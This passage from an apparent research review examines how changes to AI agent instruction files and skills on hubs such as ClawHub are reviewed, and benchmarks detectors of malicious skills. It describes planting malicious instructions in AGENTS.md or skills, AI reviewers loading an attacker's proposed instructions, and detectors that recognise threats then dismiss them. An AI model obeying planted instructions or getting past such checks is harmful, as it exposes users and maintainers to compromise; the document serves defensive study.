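| Nobody, apart from bots reporting a skipped or failed review | 717 | 0 | 0 |
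| All | 2,870 | 1,200 (42%) | 792 (28%) |

(The paper gives the share without substantive review as 71.9%, but its own counts make it 72.4%.)

A human or AI reviewer commented on 1,896 of these pull requests. In 702 of them, more than a third, no comment was about the instruction file, and reviewers usually discussed the code instead. Earlier studies of shallow review would have counted these 702 as reviewed. Nearly all of the 702 must also have changed other files, because even a bare approval counts as a comment on the instruction file when a pull request changes nothing else.

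Reviewers may read an instruction file without commenting on it. The 702 cases without a comment include any in which a maintainer read a new AGENTS.md line by line, found nothing wrong and approved it along with the code. That maintainer might have commented on a harmful line, so 27.6% is not an upper limit on the share of malicious changes that reviewers would catch.

The funnel is best read as a rough measure of how often somebody was paying enough attention to have had a chance of catching a malicious instruction. It isn't a detection rate, and this is the census's main limit for anyone worried about attacks. Yang and colleagues planted no malicious instructions and studied attention to ordinary quality problems, such as a missing command or an outdated version number. A reviewer who asks for a missing command has read at least part of the file, but could still approve a malicious instruction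 three lines further down, as the people who corrected the grammar of altered READMEs show.

The chance of a valid substantive comment is smaller when only humans are counted. The team found such comments by humans in 468 pull requests, or 16.3% of the sample.

Ordinary changes also get light review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests in open-source AI projects. About 80% of those without detectable AI use had a formal review by a human other than the author. But only 20–26% of pull requests had an inline comment from a human, excluding accounts that submit in bulk, and comments per line of code had roughly halved since early 2024. So most reviews are approvals without inline comments, whatever the file. The figure for instruction files is slightly lower, at 16.3%, but the two are only loosely comparable. The AI projects'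 figure is raised by counting inline comments that aren't substantive, and the instruction files' figure is raised because the census had already excluded pull requests without comments.

### Why these changes get less attention

In the census, 1,979 of the pull requests that edited instruction files (69.0%) also changed other files, with a median of four, and most of those pull requests included code. The largest touched 1.34 million lines. Whether instruction edits are bundled with other changes seems to depend on the file format. Shanto and colleagues, who tracked instruction files through pull requests submitted by coding agents, found that 65.2% of changes to CLAUDE.md came with code changes, while 52.5% of changes to AGENTS.md were made on their own.

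Most changes also give the reviewer no earlier wording to compare with the new text. In 1,925 pull requests (67.1%), the author only added instruction text, and 72.4% of the changed instruction files were new. When someone rewrites an existing rule, a reviewer can see the old wording and ask what was wrong with it, but a reviewer of a new file has to know the project well enough to judge each line by itself.

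Few people may know the file that well. In the histories that Shanto and colleagues followed, the median instruction file had one contributor and two recorded changes, and 40.4% of files had only one recorded change. These histories leave out edits made outside the coding agents' pull requests, so the real numbers of contributors and changes are probably higher. If a stranger proposes a change to a file with one contributor, that contributor is the obvious reviewer. But if the contributor is an attacker, perhaps one who volunteered to write the project's first AGENTS.md, there may be nobody else who could tell that a new rule is odd.

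About a third of the changes (963 of 2,870) were openly AI-written or AI-assisted. The real share is likely higher, because the team counted only explicit signs such as a bot account or a line crediting Claude Code. Of the 2,675 pull requests with data on both authorship and review, 417 were both written and reviewed by AI, and an AI was the only reviewer for 148 of those.

The trend in human review of AI-written pull requests in general is hard to interpret. In the projects that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share of merged AI-written pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. However, in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agarwal and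 colleagues point out that AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. For catching a malicious contributor, the developer cannot count, because whoever told the agent what to write is effectively the author, and an attacker would approve their own change.

### What humans and AI reviewers comment on

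Human reviewers raised a concern in 73.9% of their comments on instruction files, and AI reviewers did so in 57.4%. Another 18.9% of human comments were bare approvals. This figure leaves out many approvals, because one without a comment counted only if the pull request changed nothing but instructions. AI reviewers hardly ever just approved, but 39.5% of their comments were summaries that described the change file by file without judging it. A maintainer who sees a summary may mistake it for a review and think the file has been checked.

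The two types of reviewer also raise different concerns. The table lists some of the 16 kinds of concern, with each kind's share of all comments by each type of reviewer.

| Concern | Humans | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The text is too obvious or empty to be useful | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule or file shouldn't exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
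| A command, path or link won't work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| The text conflicts with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, grammar or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Security | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Security comments, which cover leaked secrets, overly broad permissions, prompt injection and other unsafe agent behaviour, make up 79 of the 4,789 comments on instruction files. Roughly 43 came from humans and 36 from AI reviewers. Even if each came from a different pull request, fewer than 3% of the pull requests in the sample had one. The examples in the paper concern careless permissions. For instance, a reviewer on langfuse-python noticed that a proposed setting would let Claude read a file of secrets and send its contents to the model. Nobody has counted how many of the 2,870 changes had a security problem, so it is unclear whether reviewers caught most of these problems or only a small fraction.

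A reviewer could also catch a malicious rule without thinking about security, by asking why the project needs it. A maintainer of Quarkus, a Java framework, questioned an innocent rule this way, asking whether the project was certain it wanted AIs to use a particular feature. Humans made about 105 comments of this kind and AI reviewers made about four. An attacker who takes any care will write a rule that is correctly spelled, fits the neighbouring files and contains no broken links, so it would pass the checks that AI reviewers make most often. AI reviewers almost never ask why the project needs a rule, which is the question most likely to expose a malicious one.

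When an AI reviewer raises a valid point, people may not act on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) studied 278,790 inline review conversations in 300 projects, mostly about code. Code authors adopted 56.5% of the changes suggested by humans and 16.6% of those suggested by AI reviewers. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment. A warning about stolen passwords would presumably get more attention than a suggestion about style, but the paper doesn't report adoption separately for the two.

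### Three AI reviewers against 1,912 human concerns

AI reviewers in public projects may not check for something because nobody configured them to, so Yang and colleagues also had three of them review the same changes. They restored 446 pull requests to their state at the time of review and gave each product the whole repository, along with the pull request's title and description. The products had no web access and ran their own built-in review. Two people then compared the results with 1,912 concerns that humans had raised and the team had validated. They credited an AI review with a concern only if they could quote a passage from the review that made the same point.

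| Reviewer | Model | Human concerns recovered | Security concerns recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75 (3.9%) | 1 of 38 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) | 1 of 38 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) | 0 of 38 |
| All three combined | | 132 (6.9%) | at most 2 of 38 |

In 347 of the 446 pull requests, none of the three AI reviewers raised any of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. Some of their reviews were worse than no review. OpenCode praised one instruction file for its correct folder structure, although a human reviewer had pointed out that the file mentioned a folder that didn't exist.

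These numbers are very low, partly because the test gave reviewers no credit for valid points that the humans had missed. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex reports only the two most serious levels of issue in GitHub. If the same threshold applied in the test, Codex would have omitted most missing examples and unnecessary rules by design. It did write very little, with 32% of its reviews under 600 characters. Yang and colleagues attribute its last place to lack of effort, but a high reporting threshold would produce much the same results.

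They also argue that instruction files are unusually hard for AI reviewers, because the same kinds of tools do far better on code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex recovered 20.1% of the issues humans had raised about ordinary code, Claude Code recovered 32.1%, and four tools together recovered 41.5%. But Zhang and colleagues used only the human comments they could turn into an automatic test, 234 out of 1,313. That removed most questions of judgement, which Yang and colleagues kept. A fairer comparison uses only Yang and colleagues' concerns about broken commands, paths and links, many of which a program could check. Claude Code and Codex each recovered 9 of these 134 concerns, or 6.7%. This is still far below the results for code, so instruction files probably are harder to review, though perhaps not ten times harder.

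Zhang and colleagues also asked two people to judge 92 of the AI comments, and the two rated 84% of them useful. An AI reviewer can therefore be worth having even if its comments rarely match a human's. In public projects, AI reviewers raise security concerns about as often as humans do, but in the test they found almost none of the ones humans had raised. AI and human reviewers may find different security problems, in which case a project gains from having both.

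Thirty-eight security concerns are too few for a precise estimate. A reviewer that recovered 12% of such concerns would still find at most one of the 38 about one time in twenty. Each product also ran only once. Yang and colleagues attribute the low combined result to a limit of the task rather than any one model, but only three concerns appeared in all three products' reviews, and when separate runs find mostly different things, more runs will usually find more. Stronger models have come out since the test, so its percentages may already be out of date.

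Clear instructions could also help AI reviewers, as they helped human code reviewers. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test in which Codex found 98% of the required problems when AGENTS.md contained written review rules, compared with 58.3% in the baseline. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the problems were violations of those rules, so the result doesn't show that a rule such as "look for malicious instructions" would work equally well. Still, adding such a rule would take very little effort and seems better than relying on the default review.

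### When the reviewer loads the file it is judging

Srikanth's result implies that anyone who edits a few lines in AGENTS.md can change much of what an AI reviewer reports. Yang and colleagues observe that reviewing agents usually work from the contributor's version of a project and load its instruction files as their own context. An agent asked to assess a new rule may therefore already be following it. They report that this happened in several cases in their test, but give no count.

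Some products do this by design. On 17 July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, now reads AGENTS.md, skills and other custom instructions from the proposed branch, where it had previously used the project's existing version. The reason is convenience, since a team can try out new review instructions before merging them. GitHub's documentation confirms the behaviour. For a team that trusts all its contributors, this is a sensible feature. For a project that accepts changes from strangers, it means that a stranger can propose the instructions under which Copilot reviews their own pull request. (The same update put the reviewer behind a firewall by default, which limits what it could send out if something went wrong.)

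Anthropic's GitHub action runs Claude Code on pull requests. Since version 1.0.74, before doing so, it restores the `.claude` folder and a file of tool connections from the project's existing branch. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* lists this as the fix for a security flaw.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the loading matters. It can't explain most of the misses in the test, because a third of the human concerns were about something missing from the file, and loading a file doesn't obviously stop a model from noticing a gap in it. In the best-documented attack, an attempt to replace a CLAUDE.md in February 2026, the AI reviewer had loaded the attacker's text and still refused to obey it. The effect would be easy to test directly by running the same reviewer on the same changes twice, once with the old instructions loaded and once with the new.

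Until somebody does that, loading the old version is the safer choice for a project open to strangers, and the project loses little except the convenience that GitHub wanted to offer. Loading the old version protects only against edits made in the pull request under review, so if an attacker's earlier edit to the review rules has already been merged, the old version contains it too.

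## Benchmark results for automated detectors

Detectors decide only whether a skill or a change is malicious, whereas the AI reviewers in the census comment on all kinds of quality problems. Researchers can score detectors on collections of items already known to be malicious or harmless. In these tests, the best detectors catch more than 90% of malicious skills but also flag between 6% and 24% of harmless ones. On a real hub, most of their alarms would be false.

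### Three designs

The simplest detectors search the text files in a skill for a fixed list of patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. They assign each match a severity and convert the matches into a verdict. ClawHub's own rule engine labels each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. It takes about a twentieth of a second per skill and always gives the same verdict for the same text, but it can only detect patterns its developers anticipated.

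Other detectors combine rules with a language model. Cisco's skill-scanner puts the skill's contents into a single prompt, has the model list findings with severities and explanations, and merges them with the findings from its rules. The model can add findings or raise their severity but can't remove any, so false alarms from the rules remain. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, by contrast, removes findings it can't confirm. It does this in a separate pass that reviews every finding after several models have looked for particular kinds of attack. SkillSpector then adds up the severity of the remaining findings and advises against installation if the total is high enough.

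An auditing agent opens and searches the files itself, choosing what to read next based on what it has found. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which ClawHub lists as A.I.G, gathers context, compares the behaviour described in SKILL.md with the code, and reviews its own findings. It outputs a safety score out of 100. Skill-vetter is itself a skill, a written procedure that a coding agent follows to check another skill's source, files and permissions. It produces a report, a risk level and a recommendation.

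### Six detectors on the same skills

Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the census) ran six detectors on their 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Hubs use four of them, and the other two, skill-vetter and the rule-based skillscan-security, had done well in community benchmarks. The team ran each detector that needs a language model once each with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4. The table gives each detector's result, using the best-performing model where one was needed.

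| Detector | Design | On a hub? | Model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | Auditing agent | No | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 0.943 |
| skill-scanner | Rules and model | Yes | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.919 |
| SkillSpector | Rules and model | Yes | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 0.902 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Auditing agent | Yes | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 0.898 |
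| skillscan-security | Rules | No | None | 85.1% | 50.4% | 0.771 |
| ClawHub's rule engine | Rules | Yes | None | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.139 |

Skill-vetter has the best overall score. It misses 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 6.3% of benign ones. The best detector that a hub uses is skill-scanner, which misses 4.9% of malicious skills but wrongly flags 17.8% of benign ones.

ClawHub's rule engine caught 66 malicious skills, a recall of 7.4%, and raised no false alarms. In the paper's per-dataset results, 61 of the 66 come from one set of 148 real ClawHub skills, so the rules probably reflect campaigns that ClawHub had already seen. The 7.4% isn't the recall of ClawHub as a whole, because ClawHub also runs other scanners and the test counted only "malicious" verdicts as catches, not "suspicious" ones.

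Language models help most with detecting attacks written in prose. In one dataset where the malicious behaviour is described in ordinary sentences, skill-scanner's rules caught 7.5% of malicious skills and SkillSpector's caught 11.8%. Adding Qwen3.6 raised these rates to 96.8% and 64.5%, respectively. AGENTS.md files are also mostly prose, so rules alone would probably catch few of the attacks in them.

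A more expensive model isn't necessarily better. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter wrongly flagged 30.8% of benign skills and cost an estimated 51 cents per skill. With Qwen3.6, it cost about a tenth of a cent per skill. Scanning all 85,130 skills that the team crawled on ClawHub would cost roughly $43,000 with GPT-5.4 and $100 with Qwen3.6.

### Why detectors flag harmless skills

Yang and colleagues read up to three findings from each false alarm, 2,790 in all, and sorted them by cause. The largest group (36%) concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings. Nearly half of these findings described normal use of a service. For example, a detector blocked a skill that makes phone calls for its user because the skill sent its access key to the company that issued it, which is how the skill logs in.

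Another 19% concerned code that might be vulnerable, usually with no sign that an attacker could reach it. A further 12% were real or supposed mismatches between a skill's description and its behaviour, and 10% were wording that resembled prompt injection. Some findings had little to do with the skill's intent. Detectors treated files they couldn't fully inspect as evidence of malice (6%) or applied the language model's own safety policy (3%), as when SkillSpector flagged a trading skill for having no risk warnings.

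Legitimate and malicious skills both read keys and contact servers, so a detector has to infer intent from context, as a human reviewer does. Ignoring these actions would lower its recall.

### Threats recognised and then dismissed

Rule-based detectors mostly miss an attack because no rule matches it. Yang and colleagues concluded that when detectors with language models missed a malicious skill, they had usually found the threat but failed to block the skill. This happened in 934 of 1,243 misses, about three quarters. The total covers all models and counts a skill again each time another detector or model missed it. Sometimes the detector had rated the finding too low, and sometimes a later stage had discarded it.

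In 151 of its 177 misses, skill-vetter recognised the threat but dismissed it. In 92 of these, it reasoned that the malicious instructions were harmless because the package contained no code to carry them out. The students who evaluated skills in a security course made much the same mistake when they treated a harmless script as proof that the skill was safe. In 19 other cases, skill-vetter told users to install the skill after fixing the problem.

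In 324 of its 412 misses, AI-Infra-Guard recognised the threat but dismissed it. The most common reason, in 120 cases, was that the threat fell outside the kinds of vulnerability the tool was supposed to report. In 29 cases, the finding disappeared between stages without explanation.

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, found the same weakness in their own detector. A small model selects the passages most likely to affect an agent, and a larger model classifies them. In most of the misses, the small model selected the right passage but the larger one classified it as safe.

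A hub that keeps only the final verdict therefore discards useful evidence. It could store the dismissed findings and show moderators the most serious ones, although this would give them more to read.

Yang and colleagues also tried correcting the reasoning directly. They added instructions to skill-vetter not to dismiss an identified attack for reasons like these, along with guidance on recognising harmless behaviour. On new samples, the average F1 improved in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. With GPT-5.4 on one set of 150 benign and 150 malicious skills, false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 and misses from about 11 to 6.

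In the ninth combination, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 ran on SkillSafetyBench, a benchmark the team hadn't used in its analysis. The detector missed about 109 of the 154 malicious skills before the change and 114 after it. Its recall before the change was about 29%, compared with 93.0% for the same detector and model in the main test, so the headline figures may not hold on other benchmarks.

A detector's verdict on the same skill can also change between runs. The team ran the detectors three times with Qwen3.6. On 129 of the real skills whose labels the team had re-examined, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed for 64.3%, SkillSpector's for 57.4%, skill-vetter's for 33.3% and skill-scanner's for 16.3%. Verdicts were steadier on most of the synthetic datasets. A hub could run a detector several times and have a person review skills with mixed verdicts.

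### The same detectors in other tests

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They generated 3,214 of the malicious skills, testing each with an agent in a sandbox and keeping it only if the attack worked or the agent refused. The benign skills are the most downloaded on ClawHub, so false alarms about them would affect many users.

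The full version of Sentry's scanner, which combines rules with a language model, had the highest F1 (88.6%) of the 12 detector configurations in this test. It caught 98.4% of malicious skills but also flagged 937 benign ones (23.4%). Most other configurations caught a smaller share of attacks that were purely instructions than of attacks that used code. AI-Infra-Guard caught over 99% of the attacks that used code, but 74.8% of those in prose and 35.8% of instructions that make an agent give biased or false answers.

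The detectors would have ranked very differently if the benchmark had included only real malware. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 that came from public sources. Two accounts had published 81% of those 703, and most delivered malware in the same way, which VirusTotal recognises almost every time. Guo and colleagues tested VirusTotal's combined virus scanners, so the result may not apply to the language-model check that VirusTotal provides to ClawHub.

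Cisco's skill-scanner appears in three studies, including a smaller one in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026). The studies used different language models and skills.

| Study | Malicious and benign skills | Model | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 886 and 591 | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944 and 4,000 | GPT-5.4 mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
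| Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 and 60 | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 85.0% | 66.7% |

Recall varies by ten points and the false-positive rate by almost fifty. The small model may explain part of the result in the last row, but the scanner still flagged 33 of the same 60 benign skills when it ran without a model. That run used a looser rule that counted any alert. Before relying on a published false-positive rate, a hub should measure its own rate on a few hundred skills it knows are harmless.

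Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested detection on unfamiliar skills more directly in *SkillScreen*. Their detector, a small language model trained on labelled skills, reads and scores only SKILL.md. Every skill that scores above a chosen threshold goes to a human reviewer, so a hub can decide how many attacks it is willing to miss and accept the amount of human review that requires.

To catch 99% of malicious skills from attack families absent from its training data, SkillScreen flagged 22.6% of benign skills. The share of benign skills flagged rose to 50.5% when the skills came from sources it hadn't seen in training. New kinds of benign skill caused more false positives than new attacks did. In one of these sources, the benign and malicious versions of each skill differed only in their commands, and SkillScreen flagged all 90 benign versions. GPT-5.5, which was only prompted to judge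 each skill, flagged none of them.

GPT-5.5 flagged under 1% of benign skills in both tests but caught only 72.1% of malicious skills from new attack families and 42.8% of those from new sources. Lowering its threshold to reach 99% recall made it flag at least 91% of benign skills, because its scores were too coarse.

### Evidence from running a skill

The detectors described so far only read skills. Truong-Le and colleagues also had an agent use each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. The agent worked with dummy data and recorded dangerous steps instead of carrying them out, while other tools logged network traffic, file changes and system calls. A group of language-model agents then read the evidence and gave a verdict.

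The team varied what these agents received while keeping the models the same:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill text only | 54 | 21 |
| Text and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Text and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record both raised recall and cut false alarms, which few other changes in these studies did. But the test was small, and five false alarms among 60 skills is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3% to 18%. Each skill also ran only once, and a sandbox can miss behaviour that appears only with a particular account, input or date.

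One of the five false alarms reversed the recognise-and-dismiss pattern, with the detector overriding evidence that a research tool was harmless. The tool scored below the malware threshold in the sandbox, and its installation command was judged harmless with full confidence. The final verdict was still malware, with a score of 92 out of 100.

### What the scores imply for a hub

A detector's precision on a hub follows from its recall R, its false-positive rate F and the share p of skills there that are malicious:

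precision = R × p / (R × p + F × (1 − p)).

The search of two hubs described earlier confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 160 per 100,000. If skill-vetter kept its benchmark detection rate of 93.0% and false-positive rate of 6.3%, it would catch about 146 of them and raise about 6,190 false alarms, for a precision of about 2.3%. At ten minutes per flagged skill, a moderator would need about half a year of full-time work to review them all.

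The same calculation for other detectors gives these results per 100,000 skills:

| Detector | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | 148 | 11 | 6,290 | 2.3% |
| Sandbox and agents | 136 | 24 | 8,320 | 1.6% |
| skill-scanner | 152 | 8 | 17,770 | 0.8% |
| SkillScreen, set to 99% recall | 158 | 2 | 22,560 | 0.7% |
| Sentry's full scanner | 157 | 3 | 23,390 | 0.7% |
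| ClawHub's rule engine | 12 | 148 | None in the test | 100% in the test |

Compared with skill-vetter, skill-scanner would catch three or four more malicious skills and raise about 11,500 more false alarms. The rule engine had perfect precision, with no false alarms among 591 skills, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or about 500 per 100,000.

The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum, but even with ten times as many, about four in five of skill-vetter's alarms would be false. With only the 95 that Yang and colleagues accept, its precision would be 1.4%. Precision would be higher during a large campaign such as the one in early February 2026, when Koi judged 11.9% of ClawHub's skills malicious. About two thirds of the alarms from a detector with skill-vetter's rates would have been correct then.

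Hubs can also set a stricter threshold and accept more misses. Etteib and colleagues did this with about 134,000 skills from three hubs. People reviewed 359 flagged skills, a manageable number, and confirmed 131 as malicious, but nobody knows how many attacks stayed below the threshold. A hub could sensibly use a precise detector to block skills automatically and a broader one to rank the rest for human review.

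### Detectors for changes to code

A detector that examines a change can compare the new version with the old one. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) does this for code with a tool called Lily. Like OSS-Fuzz, Lily runs the changed program on many generated inputs, in this case for ten minutes. For each input, it records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm only if the combination is unusual for the new version and the old version doesn't produce it on the same input. It then points the reviewer to the changed lines responsible.

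In tests on 13 open-source programs with real and artificial backdoors, Lily ran 20 times on each change. It detected backdoors in 90% of runs on single commits and 83% of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless commits and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases. A project with 1,000 commits a year would see about two false alarms from commits, which a volunteer could easily check.

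Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily could have prevented three real attacks, on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The evidence is strongest for vsFTPd, where Lily caught the backdoored releases in all 60 runs. For ProFTPD, it caught them in 34 of 80 runs, and the team attributes the lower rate to older test set-ups. The team didn't test Lily on XZ Utils, where Jia Tan had persuaded OSS-Fuzz to leave a feature out of its tests. To guard against such interference, the team suggests running Lily as an independent service that a project's maintainers can't switch off.

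Scores like these fall when attackers adapt to the detector, as Kokkonis and colleagues found when they simulated an attacker who had prepared for Lily.

Lily can't check an edit to an AGENTS.md, because the text does nothing until an agent reads it. A project could have an agent perform the same tasks with the old and new versions of the file and compare the logs. But agents behave differently from run to run even with identical instructions, so the comparison would probably need many runs and would still produce more false alarms than Lily.

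AI reviewers can also judge a code change by reading it. For *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues assembled 89 malicious pull requests and 50 benign ones. "Malicious" here means that the change introduces a known vulnerability or leaves one open, whatever its author intended. The team created many of the cases by reversing real security fixes or making them incomplete. For each case, they recorded the flaw in advance so they could check whether a reviewer that blocked the change did so for the right reason.

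On 31 of the malicious pull requests, the team compared CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, with its own tool, PRGuard, running on a DeepSeek model. CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the real flaw in only 16, while PRGuard blocked 22 and identified the flaw in 22. The gap in identifying flaws was widest for the 14 changes where the flaw was a missing check rather than a dangerous line. Both tools blocked 9 of these, but PRGuard identified the flaw in 9 and CodeRabbit in 3.

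PRGuard's lead over CodeRabbit depends on how the team chose the 31 cases. Twelve are vulnerabilities that PRGuard itself had discovered, using a different model. On the other 19, each tool named the real flaw in 12 cases, and CodeRabbit blocked two more changes than PRGuard. That comparison doesn't affect the finding that a change can be blocked for the wrong flaw, which also happened with the flawed Linux patches.

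PRGuard wrongly blocked 4 of the 50 benign pull requests with DeepSeek and 5 with GPT-5.5. When Chen and colleagues ran it a second time on 44 malicious pull requests, its decision to block changed for 25% of them with DeepSeek and 18% with GPT-5.5.

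## Scanner verdicts on live skill hubs

Nobody has checked every skill on a live hub by hand, so a scanner's recall there is unknown. Researchers can still measure how many skills each scanner flags and how often scanners agree. Together, ClawHub's scanners flagged about half of its skills, but they rarely flagged the same ones.

### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

For *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) collected the latest public version of 67,453 skills on 31 May 2026, along with results from three kinds of scanner. VirusTotal runs the files through about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. Static analysis searches text and code for risky patterns. SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and the access it requests, partly with a language model. The team works for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

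In the counts below, a scanner flags a skill if it rates it suspicious or malicious.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.3% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.7% |
| Static analysis only | 805 | 1.2% |
| SkillSpector and static analysis | 3,043 | 4.5% |
| SkillSpector and VirusTotal | 2,818 | 4.2% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 | 0.2% |
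| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. Of the 35,600 skills with any flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, usually SkillSpector.

### How to read an overlap of 10.4%

To measure how much two scanners agree, Koc and colleagues divide the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. Suppose scanner A flags 10 skills, scanner B flags 8, and 3 skills are on both lists. Then 15 skills have at least one flag, and the overlap is 3/15, or 20%.

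Now suppose A flags 50 skills and B flags 7, all of them among A's 50. The overlap is only 7/50, or 14%, the highest possible with those counts. When one scanner flags far more skills than the other, the overlap has to be low. The last column below, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the highest overlap each pair could have reached.

| Pair | Both flagged | At least one flagged | Overlap | Highest possible |
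|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 9,073 | 6.5% | 84.9% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 34,795 | 9.4% | 15.9% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 33,779 | 10.4% | 13.5% |

SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with the 49% expected by chance. The 10.4% figure therefore overstates how much these two scanners disagree. Koc and colleagues also report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of at most 0.082 for any pair of scanners. But unequal flag rates also limit kappa, which couldn't have exceeded about 0.14 for static analysis and SkillSpector.

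VirusTotal and static analysis disagree. They flagged similar numbers of skills, so they could have overlapped almost completely, but they had only 586 in common, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

### Different targets or mistakes

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. SkillSpector's most common finding, on 9,641 skills, concerns access beyond what a skill needs, which an antivirus engine wouldn't report. One skill openly uses an existing login to copy meeting notes to the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawHub's final verdict was clean. Both results can be correct, since the skill handles sensitive data and does what its user wants.

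ClawScan, an automated review, gives the final verdict. It uses a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, to assess the scanner results together with information about the skill's origin.

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
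| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The paper treats the bottom row as its best evidence of specialisation, with VirusTotal catching malware and SkillSpector catching risky behaviour. But SkillSpector's low detection rate, 14 of the 206 malicious skills (6.8%), may mostly reflect missing data. According to the copy of the paper on OpenClaw's site, Koc and colleagues had no SkillSpector result for the other 192, but the other copy says SkillSpector found no issues in them. If the results are missing, SkillSpector flagged every malicious skill for which it had a result.

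VirusTotal's 72.8% is also hard to interpret because ClawScan uses VirusTotal's result as an input to its own verdict, so some of their agreement is built in.

Whether a flag is a mistake depends on what it is supposed to mean. Nearly all of the 35,600 flagged skills are false alarms by ClawScan's count if a flag means "malicious", but many of the flags could be correct if it means "check this before you trust it". For example, a known OpenClaw maintainer who meant no harm published a skill for controlling a Roku television device. ClawScan rated it suspicious because it could receive commands in ways that the description didn't properly disclose, which a user would want to know.

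Even the 206 malicious verdicts don't all fit the benchmarks' definition of a malicious skill as one designed to compromise its user. One skill openly helps agents get past websites' bot defences. A hub may reasonably refuse to distribute it, but it doesn't target the person who installs it.

Human labels would help separate real disagreement from error. Koc and colleagues have some labels for skills confirmed as malicious but did not release them. They propose having people review disputed skills and record each skill's purpose, access and disclosure separately, which would be more useful than another overall verdict.

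### When nearly half the skills carry a warning

Warnings were also common in the audit reports that Yang and colleagues crawled for 85,130 ClawHub skills. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills with usable results. It reported at least one finding of any severity for 91.4%, and at least one rated high or worse for 50.4%. AI-Infra-Guard reported high or worse findings for 28.0%.

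When a scanner warns about 45.8% of skills, each warning is weak evidence that a skill is malicious. Even if the scanner caught every malicious skill, a warning would multiply the probability that a skill is malicious by only 1/0.458, or about 2.2. At the confirmed rate from the two-hub search, about 160 per 100,000, the probability would rise from 0.16% to 0.35%. A warning from a scanner that flagged only 5% of skills and caught all the malicious ones would raise it twentyfold.

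The absence of a warning could be more useful than a warning. If SkillSpector caught 94.2% of malicious skills on ClawHub, as it did in the benchmark, about 1 in 6,000 of the skills it didn't warn about would be malicious, compared with roughly 1 in 600 overall. Someone choosing between two similar skills would therefore be better off with the one that has no warning.

SkillSpector's false-positive rate in the benchmark was 22.2%, less than half its warning rate on ClawHub. Since few skills on the hub are malicious, most of the extra warnings must be for skills that aren't. The benchmark excluded risky and suspicious skills, and a hub has many of both. ClawHub may also run SkillSpector with different settings.

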